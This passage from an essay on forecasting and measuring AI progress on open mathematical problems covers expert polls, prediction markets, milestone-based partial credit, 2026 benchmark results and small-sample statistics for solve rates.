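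Thomas Bloom writes in Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary* that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem's difficulty, and often realised this only when someone found a surprisingly simple proof. Litt agrees that the best time to judge difficulty may be after a problem is solved, but he sees a danger in judging AI this way, because it is easy to read a model's proof and decide that the problem was never hard. A short proof can still be hard to find, as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was. The repeated attempts on the hypergraph problem are better evidence of difficulty, because they measure how often a solver finds the solution.

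### Litt's case against human time

Litt does not think human working time is a good measure of difficulty. The best students have about an hour and a half for each problem in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he believes professional mathematicians would often take longer. Contest problems need only a limited set of techniques, whereas professionals are used to trying anything. Specifying whose working time is being estimated answers this objection.

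His own research raises a harder objection. In 2016 he tried to solve a problem he had heard about in a talk, but made no progress. He solved it in 2024 using a result that other mathematicians had proved only in 2023. He doubts that he would have seen that their work was relevant if he had spent 100 years on the problem alone. Counting only his working hours would make the problem look too easy for someone starting in 2016, because those hours don't include the work of proving the missing result. An interviewer should therefore ask which missing results would make a problem approachable, and how likely they are to appear before the deadline.

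Litt also thinks that many problems mainly lack attention, because perhaps ten people understand their statements. His example was finding a polynomial whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M23, which Epoch AI rated as a major advance if solved. He was confident that the problem would be solved if the US government spent a substantial part of its $200 million annual mathematics budget on it. A team of mathematicians using AI solved it in August 2026. This fits his view that the problem was within reach, but because AI did part of the work, it does not show that human attention alone would have been enough.

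### Older rankings and dates

In a 1919 lecture, David Hilbert reportedly ranked three problems by how soon mathematicians would solve them. He expected the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, to come first, followed by Fermat's Last Theorem. He thought nobody in the room would live to see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Rodion Kuzmin proved that in 1930, Andrew Wiles completed his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis remained unsolved until 2026. The order was exactly the reverse of Hilbert's. The story is weak evidence about experts in general, since a random ranking of three problems has a one-in-six chance of being exactly reversed, and people probably repeat the story because he was wrong.

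Polls are better evidence because they also record the answers that nobody would remember. For *The P=?NP Poll* (2002), Gasarch asked 100 people, mostly theoretical computer scientists, about P versus NP. Of the 79 who answered a question about when it would be resolved, 17 chose a date before 2020, and all were wrong. They included Juris Hartmanis, a founder of the field, who said 2012. Another respondent, Jeff Hirst, remembered saying in the mid-1980s that the problem would be solved by 1990 "for sure".

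Stephen Fenner offered bets instead of a date. He would bet $5,000 that the problem would stay open for five years, $1,000 for ten years, $500 for 20 and $200 for 40. He would have won the first three. The smaller stakes suggest that he was less confident about longer periods, but he gave no odds, so we can't work out probabilities from them.

In Gasarch's 2002 poll, the median guess for when P versus NP would be resolved was in the 2030s. In his third poll, published in 2019 in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, it was in the 2050s. The respondents were not all the same people, but after 17 years the solution seemed about as far away as before. Lance Fortnow told Gasarch that he would always say 50 years in the future. Someone who believed that the problem had the same chance of being solved each year, about 1.4%, would make that forecast.

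Gasarch also asked how the question would be resolved. *Guess Which Way?* (2024) describes growing confidence that P does not equal NP, from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Most of this apparent rise came from fewer people declining to choose a side. In 2002, 22 of the 100 respondents gave no opinion, and in 2019 Gasarch used an online form that discouraged such answers. Among people who chose a side, the share who said P does not equal NP was 87% in 2002, 91% in 2012 and 88% in 2019.

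Experts can be confident of an answer without expecting a proof soon. In 2019, 99% of the respondents known to have thought seriously about the problem believed that P does not equal NP, compared with 87% of the others. But 55% of these experts expected a resolution before 2100, compared with 69% of the others. Difficulty may also depend on which answer is true. Gasarch asked people who believed that P does not equal NP to imagine being told that someone had just settled the question, but not how. Of the 89 who replied, 17 switched their answer to P equals NP. A single clever algorithm could prove that P equals NP, while a proof of the opposite seemed far away.

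### Forecasts tested in 2026

Two of the six open Millennium Prize Problems were solved in 2026. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September, and Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November. Williams (2026) describes both in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. These results let us check several earlier forecasts.

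Litt had given the Riemann hypothesis a 15% chance of being proved within ten years, for a squared error of 0.72. He had expected at most one Millennium problem to be solved in that time, and none by an AI system working autonomously. The Riemann proof does not refute the forecast about autonomy, because Alpöge chose the initial approach. Of the three Millennium problems he knew best, Litt rightly thought the Riemann hypothesis had the clearest route to a proof, because mathematicians had already proved a version of it for curves. Alpöge's argument derives from one of the proofs of that version. Litt misjudged the date partly because he did not expect AI to help with the main obstacles.

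Dan Romik, another member of Epoch AI's editorial board, made two predictions for the year ahead when the full collection appeared in mid-2026. He correctly expected at least one dramatic new result from AI. He also expected any breakthrough proofs to be fairly short and to consist mostly of counterexamples or rare objects, but the Riemann proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and doesn't consist mostly of either. He gave no probabilities, so neither prediction has a Brier score.

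Forecasters on Metaculus also expected a longer wait. In November 2025 their median forecast for the next solution of a Millennium problem was September 2031, five years too late. The middle half of the forecast ran from October 2028 to February 2036, so even its early end was two years late. The median for the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it had moved to about 2035 just before the announcement. He adds that many forecasters don't update their forecasts regularly, so the median can lag behind what people currently believe.

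In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Small differences in wording, or too few traders, can make the prices of similar contracts inconsistent. In July 2025, Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31%, while Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave 55% to the years 2025 to 2029. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution counts as AI solving one of these problems, the squared errors of the two forecasts are 0.48 and 0.20, respectively.

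A forecaster can score well on a narrow question while missing the main event. In December 2025, Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 5%. The answer was no, for a squared error of only 0.0025, but only because Anthropic's mathematician proved it first. The rules for settling a question matter just as much. In June 2026, Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* showed a 3% chance of an award before 2027. That contract depends on an official award by the Clay Mathematics Institute, so the low price could prove sensible even though two problems were solved that year.

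The Brier score also barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. Mowshowitz describes a test in which Claude gave the Riemann hypothesis a 0.05% chance of being solved within 40 days and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. If the event happens, the squared error is 0.999 for a forecast of 0.05% and 0.990 for one of 0.5%. The logarithmic score, −ln p, separates them more clearly, at 7.6 and 5.3. It therefore suits open problems better, but a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty. Claude's largest mistake was failing to ask why someone was posing the question, since the proof might already have appeared.

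Most of these errors had the same cause, an unexpected jump in what AI could do, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be. Forecasters who had just seen such a jump still found the next one hard to predict. OpenAI announced solutions to hundreds of open problems on 6 October, yet *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) calls the Riemann proof six weeks later a huge surprise. In the week after the proof, the market price for a resolution of P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz considers that an overreaction but also thinks 5% was too low.

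## Give partial credit through milestones and special cases

Forecasts like these depend on someone's judgement of how far away a solution is, and partial results provide concrete evidence for that judgement. A mathematician who cannot prove a conjecture may still prove one case of it, prove a weaker statement, or show that it follows from another conjecture. Such results can remove anywhere from almost none to most of the remaining work.

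### What partial results reveal

Solving a warm-up problem mainly shows that a solver understands the question. When Epoch AI first tried GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think on its open problems, both could generally solve the warm-ups but showed little promise on the open versions. They sometimes kept trying numerical optimisation on problems that probably needed a new concept. Failure on a warm-up is more informative, because a solver who can't solve it is unlikely to solve the open problem.

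Researchers also use "warm-up" for an open problem that they expect to solve before a harder one. Since the late 1970s, computer scientists have seen Valiant's conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, as a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP. The permanent of a matrix has the same formula as its determinant, but with only plus signs. Valiant conjectured that no procedure using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the matrix's size. Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of the conjecture on 23 November 2026. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) raised his confidence that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%, but had no idea whether a proof would take a week or a year.

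A weaker bound shows how far existing methods reach. The Riemann hypothesis says that every zero of the zeta function with a real part between 0 and 1 has a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A proof that none of them has a real part above 7/8 would be a weaker bound, but the gap between 7/8 and 1/2 doesn't measure how much work would remain to prove the full hypothesis.

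The value of a special case depends on how much of the problem's difficulty it contains. Erdős thought that the case of three sets contained all the difficulty of the sunflower conjecture, so a proof of that case should leave little to do. The Extended Riemann Hypothesis extends the claim of the Riemann Hypothesis to infinitely many functions, one for each number field (a number system built by adding roots of polynomials to the fractions). *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) describes proving it for some fields as one route to progress. Because infinitely many fields would remain, credit for such a proof should depend more on whether it relies on a property the other fields lack than on how many fields it covers.

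The best known constructions can hint at whether a conjecture is true. Erdős's problem 1 concerns sets of n whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. In the set of powers of two, the largest member is 0.5 × 2ⁿ. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Tom Bohman had found sets that lower this to 0.22002 × 2ⁿ, while Erdős and Leo Moser had proved that it cannot fall below a constant times 2ⁿ/√n. But the falling record was consistent with both Erdős's conjecture and GPT-6 Astra's later disproof of it.

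A conditional result proves a conjecture X by assuming another statement, A. Any proof of A then also proves X, so for every budget the chance of proving X is at least the chance of proving A. The assumption may also turn out to be unnecessary. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery assumed the Riemann hypothesis and proved that at least two thirds of the zeta function's zeros are simple, meaning that they don't coincide with other zeros. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Alpöge and Furman, 2026) presents an argument by Claude that proves the same fraction without the assumption and also shows that those zeros lie on the critical line. The paper appeared three months before anyone proved the hypothesis itself.

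Conditional results can also go out of date quickly. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) assumes that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8 and derives an upper limit on a constant that is 0 exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. Because the assumption is part of the theorem, the theorem would still hold if the proof of the 7/8 bound had contained an error. Within weeks, the proof of the full hypothesis made the limit obsolete.

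A reduction can instead show that X would imply a famous open conjecture, Y. Proving X is then at least as hard as proving Y. Adamczewski and Bloom give the example of a conjecture that implies the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Mathematicians would often treat such a reduction as the final result on X for the time being. It is progress in understanding X, but it should raise the estimate of how hard X is to prove. X might still be false and easy to disprove.

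### Multiply the chances of the stages

If a solution has to pass through k stages in order, the chance of completing all of them is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ,

where pᵢ is the chance of completing stage i once the solver has completed every earlier stage. The table gives invented figures for one solver with a fixed budget.

| Stage | Chance, given the earlier stages | Chance of getting this far | Chance of a full solution from here |
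|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a special case | 80% | 80% | 7.5% |
| Find a method that covers the general case | 50% | 40% | 15% |
| Prove the key estimate | 25% | 10% | 60% |
| Complete the proof | 60% | 6% | 100% |

At the start, the chance of a full solution is 6%. Completing the special case raises it only to 7.5%, while proving the key estimate raises it from 15% to 60%.

The calculation is useful because a 6% chance is hard to measure directly. Twenty complete attempts would have a 29% chance of all failing, and the typical error in the estimate would be 89% of the true value. Making 20 attempts at each stage instead reduces the typical error to about 50%, and takes the same total time if each stage takes a quarter as long as a complete attempt.

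On an open problem, however, nobody can start a solver at the fourth stage, because nobody has completed the third. An evaluator can instead add the missing key estimate to a Lean statement as an assumption and ask for a proof of the rest. This tests the solver on the last stage, and every success is a conditional result. If the assumed estimate is false, though, the test may be far too easy.

### How the product goes wrong

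The commonest mistake is to multiply success rates that someone measured separately. Suppose half of all attempts begin with a good idea and pass each of three stages 90% of the time, while the other half begin with a bad idea and pass each stage 10% of the time. Each stage on its own has a 50% success rate, and multiplying the three rates gives 12.5%. The true chance is

½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 36.5%.

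The product is too low because an attempt that passes the first stage probably has the good idea, and so will probably pass the others.

Dependence between stages can also make the product of their success rates too high. Suppose 80 of 100 attempts prove the special case, but 60 of those 80 use a trick that works only for that case. An evaluator then tests the next stage by starting solvers from an expert's proof that generalises, and half of them succeed. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives 40%. But only 20 of the 100 attempts produced a proof that generalises, and if half of those succeed at the next stage, the true figure is 10%.

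Estimated times need similar care, because adding the half-lives of the stages underestimates the half-life of the whole problem. If each of four stages has a constant hazard rate and a half-life of one month, the chance of finishing all four in four months is only 30%, and it reaches 50% after 5.3 months.

Counting milestones is an even worse measure of progress when one stage accounts for nearly all the difficulty. With four stages at 95% and a fifth at 1%, the chance of a full solution is 0.8%. A solver who completes the first four has passed 80% of the milestones but raised that chance only to 1%. Cotton-Barratt advises against judging a research question by its first few sub-questions, since a single one may carry essentially all the difficulty. If the fifth stage's chance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the overall estimate is uncertain by a factor of 100, and success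 on the other four barely narrows that range.

### Tests on AI agents

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this calculation in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) to estimate how often AI agents would complete tasks at which they rarely succeeded. They divided the tasks into milestones and combined the success rates for each milestone. They also tried a method called expert best-of-N, in which the agent proposes several next steps and a human expert chooses the best. They then corrected the estimate to account for the expert's help.

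Axel Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on tasks that agents could sometimes complete alone, so that they could measure the true success rate. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), they found that both methods gave less variable estimates than counting successes, but the estimates were biased. The milestone method's estimates were too low on many tasks. This can happen when an agent reaches the goal by a route that skips a milestone, because multiplying the success rates of fixed stages leaves out that route.

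Expert best-of-N gave estimates that were too low on every task, and by a larger margin. Højmark and colleagues attributed this to the way the method corrects for the expert's help. For example, if an expert picks one of ten suggestions at each of three steps, the method counts each choice as a one-in-ten chance and estimates a 0.1% chance of success. If four of the ten suggestions would have worked at each step, the agent's own chance was 0.4³, or 6.4%.

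These tasks had known solutions, so an expert could recognise a good step. On an open problem, an expert may reject an unfamiliar step that would work.

### Three ways to score incomplete work

Three benchmarks of open problems from 2026 score the submitted work directly, without multiplying stages. On problems that ask for a better bound, HorizonMath passes all answers that strictly improve on the best published result, then ranks them by relative improvement. On problems that ask whether an object exists, an answer either passes or fails. For example, if the problem asks for three Latin squares that are all orthogonal to one another, three squares with only two orthogonal pairs score no better than three random grids.

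This scoring needs no judges, but the ranking depends on how someone chose to write the bound. Raising a packing's density from 0.90 to 0.91 is a 1.1% improvement, but the same result is a 10% improvement when described as reducing empty space from 0.10 to 0.09. A pass also covers very different achievements. Wang and colleagues report six new results from GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, some resolving open questions and others improving records.

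In Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), *OpenProblemBench*, AI models judge the degree of progress. The benchmark has 82 open problems, 46 from mathematics and 36 from theoretical physics. Seven AI systems each submitted one answer per problem after up to 12 hours of work. Four evaluator models then reviewed every submission without a reference solution, and could call it solved, partial or unsolved. They graded partial results on three levels:

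- trivial, for an easy special case or a direct application of standard methods
- nontrivial, for a substantial family of cases, an improved bound or a useful reduction
- breakthrough, for removing a central obstacle.

The table gives the averages over the four evaluators for six of the systems. The last column adds nontrivial and breakthrough results to the solved problems.

| System | Judged solved | Solved or substantial progress |
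|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.0% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.0% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 6.7% | 73.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 6.1% | 74.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 5.5% | 62.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.7% | 63.7% |

GPT-6 Astra leads in both substantial progress and problems solved, but the ranking of the systems below it differs between the two measures. Kimi-K3 made substantial progress more often than GPT-5.6 Sol but solved slightly fewer problems. Web access raised Qwen3.8-Max's number of substantial partial results from 59 to 68 but left its number of solutions at five, so what helps a system make partial progress doesn't necessarily help it solve the problem.

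The grades also depend on who awards them. One evaluator counted 15 problems as solved by GPT-6 Astra, another counted 13, and the other two counted nine. The evaluators disagreed even more about partial progress. Among the Kimi-K3 submissions that they did not count as solved, the share rated as substantial progress ranged from 56% to 90%, depending on the evaluator. All four evaluators were also among the seven systems tested, so each graded its own work as well as the others'.

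FrontierMath Erdős avoids these disputes by using Lean proofs and giving no partial credit, so its successes need no interpretation. Adamczewski and Bloom list among its limitations that it gives no credit for reducing a problem to a famous open problem. A system that proved everything except one lemma would score the same as one that wrote nothing. Four of the five models they tested scored 0%, so the benchmark cannot rank those four.

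### Bounded gaps between primes

The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. A weaker statement is that infinitely many pairs differ by at most some fixed number. Mathematicians have been lowering that number since 2013, which makes the conjecture a natural test of whether progress on a weaker statement predicts how close the full problem is to being solved.

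| Date announced | Largest gap needed | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 70,000,000 | Yitang Zhang |
| 2013 | 600 | James Maynard |
| 2014 | 246 | the Polymath collaboration |
| 31 August 2026 | 240 | Julia Stadlmann |
| 3 September 2026 | 212 | Axiom Math |
| 3 September 2026 | 188 | Anthropic |
| 4 September 2026 | 186 | Weijie Su of OpenAI |

By 2014 the bound had fallen more than 99.999% of the way from 70 million to 2. By a fairer measure, it had completed 18 of the 25 halvings needed. It then did not improve for 12 years. A forecaster who extended the trend from 2013 and 2014 would have expected a proof long ago.

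The standstill was also a poor guide to how hard the next step would be. In *Bounded gaps between primes* (2026), Stadlmann explains that her bound of 240 was the smallest possible improvement. She used newer estimates of how primes are distributed and needed polynomials of degree at most 21, whereas the Polymath collaboration had used degrees up to 27. *Clusters of primes revisited* (2026) cites six papers from 2026 on such bounds. Because so many improvements arrived together, neglect probably explains part of the 12-year wait, although new AI systems explain part of the recent surge.

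Su told the journalist 韩 (2026), in the Chinese-language interview *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that an internal version of GPT-6 Astra had reached 240 on 15 August and 188 fairly soon afterwards. He said that going from 188 to 186 then took more work than anything before it. On HorizonMath's measure, the step from 240 to 188 would be a 22% improvement and the step from 188 to 186 would be 1%. The measure could not be applied to Zhang's result, because there was no earlier bound to compare it with. Yet Su considers that result the most influential advance on the problem, since it changed what mathematicians thought they could prove.

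A conditional result is the best evidence of how far the problem is from being solved. If the generalised Elliott–Halberstam conjecture about the distribution of primes is true, the bound falls to 6. That is close to the limit of sieve methods, the main tools in all this work. Because of the parity problem, these methods cannot reliably distinguish numbers with an odd number of prime factors from numbers with an even number. Su does not expect finer numerical optimisation to overcome this. The last step from 6 to 2 may therefore account for most of the difficulty, and none of the work behind the records since 2013 has tested it.

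### The zeros of the zeta function

Some partial results on the Riemann hypothesis proved that a certain share of the zeros lies on the critical line, and others limited how far from the line any zero can be.

| Date | What was proved |
|---|---|
| 1914 | Infinitely many zeros are on the line (Hardy) |
| 1974 | More than 1/3 are on the line (Levinson) |
| 1989 | More than 2/5 are on the line (Conrey) |
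| By early 2026 | More than 5/12 are on the line |
| August 2026 | At least 2/3 are on the line (Alpöge and Furman, with Claude) |
| 6 October 2026 | No zero has a real part above 7/8 (OpenAI) |
| 10 October 2026 | No zero has a real part above 0.874957 (Liu) |
| 20 November 2026 | All are on the line (Alpöge, with Claude) |

The early dates come from *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (2026). Between 1989 and early 2026, the proven share rose from 40% to 41.7%. At that rate, the other 58 percentage points would have taken about 1,300 years, but they took a few months.

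The share was also a poor milestone because it is a limiting proportion, so it could reach 100% and still leave infinitely many zeros off the line. A theorem with a larger share can also be weaker. *More than 8/9 zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) proves that more than eight ninths of the zeros are simple or on the line, but the simple ones need not be on the line. This does not improve on the two thirds that Alpöge and Furman proved to be on the line.

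OpenAI's result of 6 October settled the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that some fixed strip to the left of real part 1 contains no zeros. Earlier zero-free regions became arbitrarily narrow higher up the strip. The bound of 7/8 covered only a quarter of the distance from 1 to 1/2, but in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł says that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one. A milestone can therefore account for most of a problem's significance while leaving most of the numerical distance uncovered. The proof also needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that it would, which suggests that they had overestimated the difficulty of at least this stage.

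Four days later, *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) showed how much further the same argument could go. By adjusting its parameters, Liu lowered the bound from 0.875 to 0.874957, roughly one nine-thousandth of the remaining distance, and proved that no other choice of parameters could do better with the same estimates. This limit applied to only one method, and Liu noted that stronger estimates could improve the bound, so forecasters had little reason to conclude from it that the full hypothesis was still remote. Alpöge's proof, announced six weeks later, took a different route. Mowshowitz reports that the Lean community has since verified it.

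Some people did take the October result as a warning. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at a dinner the evening before the announcement asked him whether a proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more, and he gives the 7/8 bound as his reason.

The remaining distance did not predict the time to a solution in either history. The prime-gap bound came within a few hundred of its target and stalled, while the Riemann hypothesis was proved with three quarters of the distance still to cover. A sudden burst of progress was a better signal for the Riemann hypothesis, but the burst in prime gaps in September 2026 brought no proof of the twin prime conjecture. Two cases are too few to show how reliable such bursts are. They do suggest asking whether a new result removes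 the known obstacle, which no prime-gap record has done, before asking how much it improves the number.

### Fix milestones and weights in advance

Evaluators should write down the milestones before anyone attempts the problem, and state them as precisely as the problem itself. Otherwise they may decide afterwards that whatever a solver achieved was the important part. Each milestone needs a verifier, or named judges who did not produce the work. If there are several judges, the report should include the spread of their grades as well as the average.

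The weights can come from the estimated chances. If stage i has chance pᵢ and the whole problem has chance P, a consistent weight is

wᵢ = ln(1/pᵢ) / ln(1/P).

The weights add up to 100%, and a stage that everyone passes gets no weight. In the four-stage example, the weights are 8%, 25%, 49% and 18%. Completing the first two stages earns 33%, instead of the 50% it would earn if all milestones counted equally. In the example with one very hard stage, the four easy milestones earn about 1% each and the last earns 96%. If nobody can estimate the chance of passing the hardest stage, it is safer to give that stage too much weight than too little.

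A complete solution should earn full credit even if it skips every milestone, because the planned route may not be the one that works. For bounds, evaluators should choose the scale in advance and set thresholds that would take a new idea to reach, such as moving a zero-free bound from 7/8 to 3/4. This prevents many tiny improvements from earning as much as a real advance. Evaluators should record reductions to famous open problems separately, since these are valuable results that raise the estimate of difficulty. They should also report the solve rate on its own, so that partial credit can't be mistaken for a solution.

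Finally, forecasters can test a milestone by estimating the chance of a full solution if it is reached and if it isn't. For the Extended Riemann Hypothesis, Cook reports a proof on 12 October 2026 that none of the functions it covers has a zero with a real part above 31/32, and a paper first posted on 20 October lowers this bound to about 0.87489. A forecaster could now record the chance of a full proof within a year if the bound falls below 3/4 by a certain date, and the chance if it doesn't. If the two probabilities are the same, the milestone doesn't help predict a full proof. If they differ, the Brier score can later show, over enough problems, whether the difference was justified.

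## Draw conclusions from few or no successes

Partial credit can't replace the solve rate, and for hard open problems an evaluator often has to estimate that rate from a handful of solutions or none. FrontierMath Erdős is a good dataset for seeing what an evaluator can conclude from such small counts, because it reports failures along with successes.

### One attempt at each conjecture

Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures that Bloom chose from 652 open Erdős problems. In each attempt, a model worked alone until it had a proof or disproof that passed the Lean checks, or had spent $300 or 72 hours. It had Lean, a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no internet access. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

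Astra's score depends on the exact budget limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software used Sol's, which were about half as high. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated every cost and excluded a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405. With a limit of about $550, the score would have been three.

Two solutions in 68 attempts is 2.9%. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, the chance of exactly k solutions in n attempts is

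C(n, k) s^k (1 − s)^(n−k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. An exact 95% interval contains every s that fits the result reasonably well. Its lower end is the s at which two or more solutions would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the s at which two or fewer would. For 2 of 68, the interval runs from 0.4% to 10.2%. At $300 per attempt, the expected cost of a solution is therefore somewhere between $3,000 and $84,000, a range that the single figure of $10,000 conceals.

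The usual shortcut is to take the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n). Here it gives −1.1% to 7.0%, which includes impossible negative rates. For a model with no solutions in one run, it gives 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the model can never succeed. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) cites earlier work showing that such intervals are too narrow on small benchmarks.

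Ye also separates two questions that one interval does not suit equally well. The first is how often Astra would solve other problems of the same kind. The exact interval is valid for this question if the 68 are a random sample of those problems, but Bloom picked them by hand. The second is how often Astra would succeed if it tried the same 68 again. Here the interval is too wide if Astra's solve rate on most of them is close to 0% or 100%. In the extreme case where two conjectures have a solve rate of 100% and the other 66 have a rate of 0%, every run produces exactly two solutions.

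### Two solutions against none

Astra's 2 of 68 looks better than Sol's 0 of 68. Because both models tried the same conjectures, the right comparison is McNemar's test, which ignores every problem on which they had the same result. That leaves two problems, both solved by Astra alone. If the models were equally good, each of these problems was as likely to favour Sol as Astra. The chance that both would favour the same model is

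2 × (1/2)² = 50%.

This is the exact p-value, and it means the benchmark run alone gives almost no reason to think Astra is better. For a p-value below 0.05, one model would have to solve at least six problems that the other didn't, with none the other way round.

Even a small test can distinguish models that differ greatly in ability. First Proof (2026) set ten research problems whose contributors already had solutions. ProofCouncil, a system built on Astra, answered nine correctly, Astra alone answered seven, and a system based on the open-weight model Kimi K3 answered none. The difference between nine and none has a p-value of 0.004, and the difference between seven and none has a p-value of 0.016. For nine against seven, the p-value is at least 0.5, regardless of which problems each system answered correctly.

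### What repeated attempts add

After the benchmark run, Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's setup. These raised the number of conjectures Astra had resolved from two to five. The table includes the benchmark attempts.

| Problem | Solved in | 95% interval for the solve rate | Working time of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | 54% to 100% | 5 to 19 hours |
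| 126 | 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% | 8 to 17 hours |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 7% to 93% | 27 and 84 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% | 41 hours |

For problems 74 and 126, the repeated attempts measure difficulty directly. Astra's six solutions to problem 74 cost between $47 and $271. The middle two cost $150 and $183, so about $167 is a reasonable estimate of the budget that gives Astra a 50% chance of solving it. The true budget lies outside the range of the six costs only if all six fell on the same side of it, which has a 3% chance (2 × (1/2)⁶). The range from $47 to $271 is therefore a 97% interval for the difficulty of problem 74. For problem 126, four solutions give a range of $154 to $249, but with only 87.5% confidence. Most attempts on problems 548 and 571 failed, so their difficulty is probably higher than the budgets Epoch AI tried.

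The repeats also help compare Astra with Sol, even though Sol had no extra attempts. All ten of Astra's solutions to problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, so Sol's one failure on each is a fair comparison, apart from the changes in setup. The comparison should exclude Astra's two successes in the benchmark run, because they are the reason for looking at these problems. On problem 74, that leaves five successes by Astra and one failure by Sol. If the models were equally good at it, any of the six attempts was equally likely to be the failure, so the chance that it was Sol's is one in six. On problem 126, with three successes and one failure, the chance is one in four. The chance of both is 1/24, or about 4%. The same one-sided reasoning gives 25% for the benchmark run alone.

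Different runs may also find different solutions. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that the six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, that the four proofs of problem 126 also used three, and that the two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same. Having several independent solutions would help explain why Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time. Its results vary more on harder problems, as do those of other models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 research-level problems with known answers. Each run solved six problems, but only four were solved in both.

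The rates for problems 1, 548 and 571 are probably too high, since these problems are in the table only because Astra solved them at least once. Suppose Astra had a 5% chance of solving each of 20 conjectures on any one attempt. After three attempts at each, it would have solved about three of them, and those would show rates of at least 33%. A fair estimate needs attempts that begin after the first success.

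### When every attempt fails

Astra failed on the other 63 conjectures. At a solve rate of s, the chance of failing n independent attempts is (1 − s)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest solve rate that the failures leave plausible:

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3/n.

| Failures, with no success | Upper 95% limit on the solve rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
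| 10 | 26% |
| 68 | 4.3% |
| 172 | 1.7% |

The limit of 4.3% applies to each of the four models that solved nothing in 68 attempts. It is higher than Astra's observed 2.9%, which also shows that the benchmark run does not distinguish Astra from those models.

Epoch AI tried 56 of the 63 conjectures between two and five times each, for a total of 172 failures. Pooling these failures suggests a solve rate below 1.7%. But for a single conjecture that Astra failed three times, the upper limit is 63%.

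The pooled figure applies to every conjecture only if all 56 have the same solve rate. If the rates differ, it can at best set an upper limit on their average. For example, one conjecture could have a solve rate of 60% while the other 55 had a rate of zero. The average would be only 1.1%, and there would be a 6% chance that all three attempts at the solvable conjecture failed. A forecaster who applied the pooled limit to that conjecture would underestimate its solve rate by a factor of at least 35.

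The 56 conjectures were grouped only because Astra failed on them, so 1.7% is too low even as a limit on their average solve rate. Suppose that 61 conjectures all had a solve rate of 5% and a model tried each one three times. It would solve about nine, and the other 52 would account for 156 failures. Pooling those failures would put the solve rate below 1.9%, although it is really 5%. To avoid this error, an evaluator must choose the group before seeing the results or include the solved problems in the calculation.

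The limit also applies only to Astra. According to Epoch AI's tally, other people and AI systems had solved 12 of the 63 conjectures by 29 October.

### A model in which solve rates differ

The beta-binomial model uses successes and failures together and allows each problem its own solve rate. It assumes that the rates follow a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

s^(a−1) (1 − s)^(b−1).

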